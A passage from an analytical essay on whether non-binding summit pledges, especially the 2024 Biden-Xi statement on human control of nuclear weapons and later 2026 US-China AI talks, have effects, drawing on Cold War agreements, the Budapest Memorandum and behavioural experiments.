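Negotiations can also change what officials believe. In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), Joseph Nye distinguished between governments that learn better ways to reach their existing goals and governments that revise their goals. Missile defence is the usual example. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the American argument that defences would speed up the arms race, because he thought defending one's own people was obviously right. Five years later his government signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. It may have come to accept the argument, or it may have feared losing a race against better American technology.

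The same doubt applies to China. It had few arms control specialists when it joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, and had to train more to take part. In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), Iain Johnston concluded that Beijing had mostly adapted its tactics to outside pressure rather than changed its thinking. His later book *Social States* (2008) gave more weight to China's concern for its image, which he thought helped explain why China signed the nuclear test ban treaty even though the treaty limited its ability to improve its weapons.

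Either kind of learning takes years of meetings, preferably among the same people. A summit statement can help if it gives officials a reason to hold those meetings, but the Lima statement did not schedule any.

### Why shallow agreements often stay shallow

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who had earlier warned against reading too much into high rates of compliance, modeled how multilateral groups grow in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, groups end up with deeper cooperation if the most willing states begin alone and admit others gradually. This contradicts the belief of many diplomats that the best way to reach a demanding agreement was to bring every state into an easy one and tighten it later.

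States that join an easy agreement at the start gain a vote on every attempt to tighten it. In a simplified example, five states want limits of 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2 on a scale where 10 is the strictest. If all five join at the start and decide by majority, they settle on 5, the middle state's choice. If the two states that want the strictest limits first agree on 8 and admit others only on those terms, the limit can stay near 8 as membership grows, provided the others would rather join than stay out.

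The United States, Britain and France resembled such a core in 2022, when they made their wider promise of human control. China never joined on those terms, and at Lima the United States accepted the narrower sentence that China was willing to affirm. The model is about large groups, and two states alone may be unable to go beyond the depth that the less willing one accepts. It still gives a reason to expect the next text to stay close to that depth unless China's preferences change.

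Shallow agreements sometimes deepen quickly. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not oblige them to cut any chemical. In September 1987 many of them agreed to specific cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The convention had given governments a forum in which to act, but much of their reason for acting was the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which scientists reported between the two agreements.

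### The Basic Principles and the Incidents at Sea agreement

On 29 May 1972, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, twelve general statements about how the superpowers should behave. The two governments promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and nuclear war, which both already said they wanted to avoid. They also agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with this aim. Brezhnev valued the document because it treated the Soviet Union as an equal, but Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger took it less seriously.

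The 1972 Basic Principles Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not survive its first crises. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the superpowers armed opposite sides. Brezhnev threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces on alert around the world. The Soviet Union and Cuba later intervened in Angola and Ethiopia, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Each side could see what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Moscow believed it could support revolutions abroad and still practise peaceful coexistence, while Washington saw that support as seeking unilateral advantage. The political scientist Alexander George concluded that the text had concealed this disagreement instead of resolving it.

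Four days earlier, the two governments had signed a much more modest agreement, the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to observe the existing international rules for preventing collisions, so part of it restated the law. It also banned simulated attacks, set out signals for ships to use, and required the two navies to review how it was working every year. Naval officers continued to meet through the 1980s, although relations between their governments had collapsed.

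The two governments signed both agreements at the same summit, so the state of relations between them cannot explain the difference. The naval agreement set out what a captain should do when a Soviet ship approached, and it established regular meetings where specialists could discuss what had gone wrong.

### Helsinki

The Helsinki Final Act is probably the most productive example of a pledge that restated existing commitments. Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and almost every European country, signed it on 1 August 1975. It was not legally binding, and its ten principles, which included respect for human rights, mostly repeated the UN Charter and other texts the signatories had already accepted. The Soviet Union agreed to the human rights language to get the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured his colleagues that the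 government would still decide for itself what happened inside the country.

Daniel Thomas traces what happened next in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). The signatories had promised to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others formed a group in Moscow to document violations. Activists in Czechoslovakia cited the act in Charter 77, their manifesto of January 1977, and the US Congress created a commission to monitor compliance. These groups sent each other evidence, and Western diplomats presented it at the follow-up meetings the act provided for, which began in Belgrade in 1977. Soviet officials protested but did not walk out, because they wanted to keep the parts of the bargain they liked.

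The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sent him to a labour camp, and by 1982 they had broken up the Moscow group. Thomas argues that the movement still weakened communist rule by giving its opponents a common language and Western governments a continuing reason to raise their cases. Economic failure and Gorbachev's decision not to use force probably mattered far more to communism's collapse. But dissidents cited the text by name from the beginning, so the claim that they used it does not depend on how communism ended.

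The act's military provisions grew stricter in ways that are easier to measure. In 1975 the signatories agreed to announce army exercises of more than 25,000 troops 21 days in advance. A follow-up meeting in Madrid authorised negotiations in Stockholm, which in September 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and added a right to inspect on the ground. Gorbachev's willingness to accept inspectors was essential, but when he came to power in 1985 the negotiations were already under way and the participants had ten years of experience with the weaker rule.

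### Detargeting

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, made a similar announcement in Beijing in June 1998. These pledges did more than restate existing policy, because crews removed or replaced the target data in their missiles. An American missile launched by accident would then probably have landed in the ocean. But crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could check the target data in the other's computers.

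The Chinese case is the closer parallel to Lima. Beijing wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but Washington refused, and the two governments settled for detargeting. That agreement did not lead to talks on how either country operated its missiles. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake, and China suspended its arms control talks with the United States. Russia and the United States did negotiate further after 1994, but they had been reducing their arsenals before their detargeting pledge, and none of their later treaties built on that pledge.

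| Agreement | Could others see a breach? | Did it arrange further meetings? | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Yes, but the parties disagreed about what counted as one | No | Mutual accusations |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Every year | Regular naval contact for the rest of the Cold War |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Monitoring groups, and inspections from 1986 |
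| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | No | No | No further limits on targeting |

Helsinki had a timetable and a published text, and outsiders could observe breaches. Some people were willing to use the text against their own governments, and the bargain gave the reluctant party something to protect. The Helsinki meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, so good relations were not the cause. A handful of cases is too few to tell which of these features mattered most. The Lima statement's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons was a published sentence with none of the other features, and no group like Orlov's could inspect a nuclear command system.

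### From Woodside to Shenzhen

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came mainly from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's technology companies. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting. Six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, the White House readout described their remarks on AI as building on the Geneva dialogue.

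The sequence then stopped. Trump took office in January 2025, and the two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks that year. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce when they met in South Korea in October 2025, and Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

AI talks resumed in September 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations. China's state broadcaster reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations for the US and China, discussed AI in New York during their eighth round of economic talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Commerce Ministry accurately described this as the first such dialogue within the trade mechanism, but did not mention the Geneva meeting of 2024.

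Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh item sets up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

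The American version is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House did not define "incident" and that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

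It is doubtful that the November exchange took place as planned. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, when the dialogue would first meet, and she referred the question to another department, according to the *Beijing Daily*. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still pending and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session. They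 might count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

In a television interview on 20 November, the day after that conversation, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", Reuters reported.

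A rule for any military decision would cover a missile-defence system that fires by itself at an incoming rocket, while a rule for launching major operations would not. Both rules go beyond the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who merely receives a report of a machine's decision could count as involved.

China's published account does not confirm the understanding. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions and attributes the remark to Xi alone. Chinese summaries leave out a good deal, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. But after Lima, both governments'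 readouts included the nuclear sentence on the day of the meeting, so the evidence for a shared commitment is weaker this time. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), nine days after the summit neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Whether Lima caused any of this

The documents up to the Lima statement refer to one another, but those references stop after it. If the statement had helped bring about the agreements of 2026, one might expect the people who made those agreements to mention it.

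| Date | Step | Who handled it | Earlier AI agreement it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Security officials and diplomats | Woodside |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | Biden and Xi | Geneva, in the American readout |
| September 2026 | AI talks in New York | Bessent and He | None in the Chinese briefing |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Trump and Xi | None in the Chinese list |
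| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | None in Bessent's reported remarks |

American silence about the work begun in Woodside and Lima proves little, because Trump was unlikely to credit Biden with an achievement. China's silence is slightly stronger evidence. Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, explained on 28 September why China wanted to keep talking. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, he described the AI dialogue as part of the "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" that Xi was building with Trump. He could have presented it as a continuation of the earlier work, but China also had a reason to let Trump think of the dialogue as his own.

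Xi's wording is not evidence of Lima's influence either. He said in Washington and again in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, but China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, thirteen months before Lima.

Shared alarm about AI explains the September agreement better. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced they were slowing development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing warnings. The agreement's subject matter also fits this explanation, because governments worried about dangerous models would want to alert each other to incidents and compare ways of testing, neither of which the Lima statement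 mentions. Improving trade relations then gave the two governments an occasion to discuss AI, since Bessent and He were already meeting.

The United States and China remained rivals despite their alarm. Two weeks before the summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A fairly small amount of shared fear was apparently enough for the two countries to promise to talk.

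Lima is more likely to have contributed to the understanding on military AI than to any other step. The understanding has less to do with laboratory incidents, and it extends Lima's idea about human decisions from nuclear weapons to other military operations. Chinese officials had already approved one sentence on the subject, which may have made it easier for them to approve a second. But both governments had declared similar policies on their own by then, so the understanding could have come about without Lima. Lima's contribution might also have been small. If it raised the chance of such an understanding from 30 to 36 per cent, for example, there would be only about a one-in-six chance that the understanding depended on it. A negotiator's account, or a Chinese draft that borrowed the Lima wording, would be better evidence than the similarity between the two agreements.

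### Building on the sentence

Some analysts wanted governments to treat Lima as the start of technical work. Three weeks after the summit, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that keeping a human in the loop would not by itself prevent AI from causing a nuclear accident, since the human might rely on faulty information. They proposed judging a whole command system by how likely it is to produce an accidental launch, much as regulators judge civil nuclear plants. This would deepen the promise by extending it to early-warning systems. Each government would have to study its own system closely, but would not have to show the other the results.

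ABC News reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the working-level contacts agreed in September might make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Similarly, the annual meeting under the Incidents at Sea agreement mattered as much as the text. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

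The Trump administration has also set limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That would still allow a modest agenda between two governments. They could set a fixed date for military officers to meet each year and first discuss what "involved" and "control" mean. Such a meeting would require no inspections, and if one government cancelled it, the other would know.

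## How a pledge without new obligations can do harm

Critics argue that a pledge that restates existing policy can do harm, even though it requires neither government to change what it does. A government that believes the pledge may lower its guard, and the public may worry about the danger the pledge names while neglecting a bigger one. Leaders may also settle for restating policy when they could have negotiated a limit, or use up effort and credibility that they will need later.

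These charges are hard to reconcile with the complaint that nobody believes such pledges, since a promise that everyone ignores cannot give anyone a false sense of security. Both criticisms can hold only if people react differently to the same pledge, as a general staff may disregard a promise that reassures a parliament.

### False reassurance and the Budapest Memorandum

False reassurance does harm when it persuades a state to give up protection it needs. Suppose a state must spend 10 to protect itself and would lose 100 if it were attacked while unprotected. Protection is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. If the real chance is 20 per cent but a rival's pledge convinces the state that it is only 5 per cent, the state gives up protection, which saves 10 but exposes it to an expected loss of 20.

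Critics of weak promises usually cite Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. That figure comes from *Why care about Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum* (2019), an article for the Stanford research centre CISAC by Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador who helped negotiate the memorandum. Moscow kept the launch codes, but the warheads, missiles and bombers were on Ukrainian soil. President Leonid Kuchma signed the memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994 with Boris Yeltsin, Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, John Major. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

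Five of the six clauses in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) reaffirm promises that the three powers had already made. James Timbie, another American negotiator, explained in the Belfer Center's *Ukraine Illuminated Insiders Parse 1994 Budapest Memorandum Then and Now* that the United States would not sign a legally binding document on Ukraine's security but would repeat commitments it had accepted elsewhere.

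| What the three powers promised Ukraine | Where the promise came from |
|---|---|
| To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | The Helsinki Final Act |
| Not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | The UN Charter |
| Not to use economic pressure to bend it to their interests | The Helsinki Final Act |
| To seek immediate Security Council help if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons | Declarations of 1968 to NPT members without nuclear weapons |
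| Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them together with a nuclear-armed state | Each power's earlier declarations to such members |
| To consult if questions arose about these commitments | New |

Britain and the United States did not promise to defend Ukraine. They offered "assurances" but refused to offer "guarantees", a word that implied military force, as CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* explains. The Russian and Ukrainian versions of the memorandum used the word for "guarantee", so American officials read a statement into the record that the word meant only "assurance", according to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in a Yale journal.

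Russian troops seized Crimea in February 2014, and Russia declared it annexed in March. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum promised. On 4 March Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris the next day, but Russia's foreign minister, who was also in the city, did not join them. On 19 February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times to convene the signatories and would try again. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later.

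The Budapest Memorandum clearly failed to protect Ukraine, but it is less clear that it deceived anyone. Pifer writes that the assurances played a key role in persuading Kyiv to disarm. Ukraine's parliament had approved membership of the NPT in November 1994 on condition that the nuclear powers first sign a document on Ukraine's security. Yet *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* says Kyiv knew no American troops would come. Pifer has also argued that neither Americans nor Ukrainians foresaw what Russia would do in 2014 and 2022, but an article in Lawfare disputes this, citing the historical record. If the article is right, Ukraine knew the promise was weak when it accepted it.

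Ukraine may have had little choice but to give up the weapons. Pifer said in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre 2026) that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia and that replacing it would have cost a huge amount. He also doubted that most countries would have embraced a nuclear-armed Ukraine. Ukraine also received more than a pledge in return. The United States paid to dismantle the weapons, and Russia supplied reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads.

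Ukraine's neglect of its army may be better evidence than its nuclear disarmament that the Budapest Memorandum gave false reassurance. In March 2014, the country's acting defence minister told parliament that only about 6,000 infantry were ready for combat. But two decades of tight budgets and corruption explain most of that neglect, and nobody has shown that trust in the memorandum explains the rest.

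### Whether the text helped Ukraine after the breach

Defenders of the memorandum reply that it gave Ukraine and its supporters something to invoke. In 2014 the United States, Britain and Ukraine all called the annexation a blatant violation of the assurances, as The Cipher Brief's *Security Assurances and Lasting Peace in Ukraine* recounts. Pifer argued in Brookings' *The Budapest Memorandum and U.S. Obligations* that the breach obliged Washington to support Ukraine. In October 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN, almost 20 years after signing it. Registration alone does not make a text legally binding, but Kyiv evidently still saw value in the document.

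The reply works better for condemnation than for aid. A General Assembly resolution of March 2014 cited the memorandum in support of Ukraine's borders and passed by 100 votes to 11, though it also cited the UN Charter, which would have been enough to condemn the annexation. Barack Obama declined to send lethal weapons after 2014, Donald Trump approved anti-tank missiles in 2017, and Joe Biden sent tens of billions of dollars' worth of arms after the 2022 invasion. The memorandum did not change during that time, so it cannot explain why the help grew. Germany and Poland, which did not sign the memorandum, also became major suppliers of weapons.

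Still, Ukraine and its friends keep using the memorandum. *Ukraine kept its word* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026, the memorandum's 32nd anniversary, Clinton wrote that Ukraine had kept its side and had every right to expect the others to keep theirs. *Could a Breached 1994 Accord Provide Diplomatic Cover for Ukraine Talks?* (Downes, 2022) pointed out that Russia had never formally repudiated the memorandum and that its consultation clause might still be useful. The memorandum gave Ukraine an argument that has some value when it needs weapons, but Ukraine had hoped for safety.

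The comparison with Lima is limited because neither the United States nor China gave up a weapon or a sensor in return for the sentence on human control. Military planners who cannot inspect a rival's command system also have little reason to relax because of one summit. It is therefore conjecture that the pledge falsely reassures either government. The public is easier to reassure, because most people will hear only that the presidents agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

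### Warnings, options and time

The presidents' agreement is much narrower and leaves out the rest of the nuclear command system. China and the United States have both been exploring AI for that system, as Mennesson and Harjani wrote for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Some uses, such as predicting when a component will fail, seem fairly safe, but a mistake in early warning could be catastrophic.

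With no record of nuclear war to learn from, a system might mistake an unfamiliar event, such as falling space debris, for an attack. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000. If it examines 1,000 harmless events a year, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, it will raise about one false alarm a year and about one true alarm every 1,000 years. An officer who has heard that the system is 99 per cent accurate may not realise that almost every alarm will be false.

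Automation bias makes that mistake more likely. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes it as the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of important events. Students with an aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the same events when it failed to point them out, although their instruments showed everything they needed.

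Training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. But a president is unlikely to be an AI expert, and neither experiment involved anything like the stress of a nuclear alert.

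In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed that people can resist a machine's warning. When satellites detected what appeared to be five American missiles, he judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Sunlight on clouds had set off the sensors. He might have found it harder to doubt a system that combined many sources into one high-confidence estimate.

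AI can also influence which options leaders see. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses generated by an algorithm. If every option is a military strike, a leader may not think of waiting or calling the other side. A human would still choose, so both governments could use such a system without breaking the promise they made at Lima.

Shorter decision times make all this worse. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and that new gliding missiles could cut this to under ten minutes because they steer around sensors. Suppose an attack takes 25 minutes to arrive, officers need five to assess it, and a launch order needs five to reach the missiles. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If the warning comes only 12 minutes before impact, the president has two. Countries with infrared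 satellites should lose less time, because they can see the rocket that launches a glider, though they may not know where the glider is heading.

AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to AI, so Biden and Xi easily ruled out something in Lima that "they would never have considered anyway". The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It recommends that governments regulate gliding missiles and teach leaders what AI can and cannot do instead of pursuing "purely symbolic measures".

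The article is probably right about leaders' present intentions, though public tenders are poor evidence of a country's most secret programmes. Its claim that leaders will not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement is too strong, because automation bias changes the judgement itself. A leader who defers to a machine may therefore feel fully in charge.

Nobody has measured whether the Lima sentence diverted attention from these dangers. The fear of a machine that starts a nuclear war is much older than the Lima meeting, as AI Frontiers itself shows with a film from 1957. The texts adopted since the meeting are mixed evidence. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution took note of the Lima statement and also covered whole command systems, while the US Senate committee's draft ban covered only the launch decision.

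Defenders of the sentence can say that a narrow rule is a place to start. Kimball calls human control "necessary" but "insufficient", and wants the nuclear powers to add technical talks and regular reports on how their armed forces use AI. Mennesson and Harjani thought in October 2025 that further steps were unlikely soon. The understanding Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen proved them partly wrong by extending the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to other military operations. But it did not cover warnings or advice, where the two armed forces already see advantages in AI.

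### When a sentence replaces something harder

Leaders like to leave a summit with a result, and a pledge that restates existing policy is quicker to produce than an agreement with limits and inspections. If the pledge satisfies the public, pressure for the harder agreement may fade. Reuters reported that after the Shenzhen summit Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements but gave no specifics about the trade talks. This shows how useful such a pledge can be to a government, but not that it took the place of another agreement, because American officials had said beforehand that they would announce no trade agreements.

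An experiment on climate pledges offers some indirect evidence. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the main novelty of the Paris Agreement, which is that countries set their own targets and then review each other's efforts. They recruited 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into 39 groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed to the common pool paid each group member 5 cents.

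The pool could also protect the group from a catastrophe that would cost each member €20. The catastrophe was certain with 50 chips or fewer, and each further chip cut its probability by two percentage points, reaching zero at 100. Above 50 chips, a student who contributed a red chip worth €1 therefore got back only 45 cents on average, while the group gained €2.25. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each student had a reason to hold back.

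The students first proposed group targets, and the median became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded each other on the German school scale, where 1 is very good and 6 is insufficient. The grades had no direct effect on earnings.

| When students graded each other | Change in proposed targets | Change in contributions |
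|---|---|---|
| After pledging, before contributing | Up by 13 chips | No significant difference |
| Between the two stages of contributing | Up by 6 chips, not significant | No significant difference |
| After contributing | Up by 13 chips | 19 per cent higher, but possibly by chance (*P* = 0.112) |

Without review, the average proposal was 79 chips. Review thus raised what the students proposed much more than what they gave. At best, it cut the probability of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent, which still left most groups likely to suffer it. Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

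This experiment does not show that pledges crowd out action, because every group made pledges. It compared pledges that others reviewed with unreviewed ones. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review harmed cooperation, and they recommend keeping it and adding other measures. A pledge that restates existing policy also differs from a climate target because it asks for no contribution that could fall short.

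*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) found a more encouraging result when players had a veto. Two players each had 12 units and pledged some of them to a common pool, and the pledges took effect only if both players accepted them. In the basic version, each kept 12 units if either refused. If one player pledged everything and the other pledged half, a refusal by the generous player would lose that player 1.5 units and the other 7.5. The veto raised joint earnings in every version, and in the basic version the benefit lasted for all 20 rounds. The veto let players who were willing to contribute test their partners without risk. Biden and Xi had no such package to accept or refuse, but two governments could create one by making each side's offer on testing or reporting conditional on the other's.

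The closest evidence for substitution comes from another experiment on climate policy. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a painless measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when they told people how little the painless measure would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. A sentence in a summit statement could weaken support for stricter arms control in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

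The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground is a suggestive precedent from arms control. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but governments kept testing underground, and the United States conducted roughly two thirds of its tests after signing. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996. However, the two superpowers had failed to agree on inspections for a comprehensive ban, so one may not have been achievable in 1963 even without the partial treaty.

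The same doubt applies to Lima. China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier, and the two governments were not close to an agreement on AI in early warning. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) argued that a nuclear pledge was far easier to reach than limits on other autonomous weapons, because most armed forces want the faster response those weapons offer. If so, the harder agreement would have been out of reach even without the pledge.

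### What the sentence costs in bargaining and trust

American officials sought a Chinese commitment on human control for months before Lima. They could have used some of that time to press for advance notice of missile tests or regular meetings between officers. China may also have asked for a concession in return, but none is public. Both harms are therefore plausible but undocumented. Biden also had little time left to negotiate anything more ambitious.

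There is better evidence that broken promises damage later ones. *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared agreements that required full cooperation with modest ones that required only a minimum contribution. When players could not punish each other, the modest agreements worked better. Groups agreed to full cooperation at the start, but some members broke the agreement and cooperation collapsed. When players could punish each other, the full-cooperation agreements did better.

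This result supports restating pledges more than their critics might expect. Such pledges are modest, and since nobody could easily punish a breach of the Lima statement, a modest promise may have been the sensible choice. The experiment did not test promises that everyone keeps but that mean little. The idea that governments devalue their words by issuing too many such statements remains conjecture.

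A breached pledge can make a state distrust similar pledges. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry cited the experience of Budapest when it said that it would accept no substitute for full membership of NATO, the Western military alliance. A government also makes its later promises less credible if it stresses how little it has promised when a promise becomes inconvenient. Washington had already weakened the Budapest promises in this smaller way in 2013, when Belarus, which had received the same assurances in 1994, complained that American sanctions amounted to economic coercion. The US embassy in Minsk answered that the sanctions were consistent with the memorandum, but also that the memorandum was not legally binding.

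### Limiting the damage

More precise wording would help most with warnings of attack. The American armed forces look for confirmation of an attack from two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. Both governments could promise to require such confirmation before anyone recommends a launch, and specify that an AI system's analysis of one sensor's data does not count as the second source. This would restate existing practice for the United States but might be a new obligation for China, which is still building its early-warning network. Such wording would leave less room for dispute than "control" or Bessent's "involved".

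The Budapest signatories promised to consult but named no body and set no dates, so Russia could stay away. In 1972, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission that met at least twice a year to discuss compliance with their arms agreements. Washington and Beijing could give a similar task to a named group of officers. The group could meet as part of the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026, but according to ChinaTechNews.com, the testing exchanges Bessent described concern advanced models before their release, and nuclear warning needs people from the armed forces.

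Those officers could compare procedures without revealing codes or sensor data. They might discuss how they train crews to question a machine's warning, how often exercises include deliberately wrong advice, and whether a leader hears when human analysts disagree with the software. Kimball also proposes independent audits and "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Both governments could publish general reports, but they would probably refuse the audits because auditors would learn how the command system works.

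Finally, governments could admit what a pledge leaves out. The carbon tax experiment suggests that people are less likely to mistake a small measure for a solution when someone tells them how small it is. After the next summit, either government could say in its readout that the promise on human control does not cover AI in early warning, intelligence or planning, and that officials will discuss those subjects at a meeting on a named date. Without a date, the list of exceptions might look like permission. Neither government would need the other's consent, since each already writes its own account of their summits.
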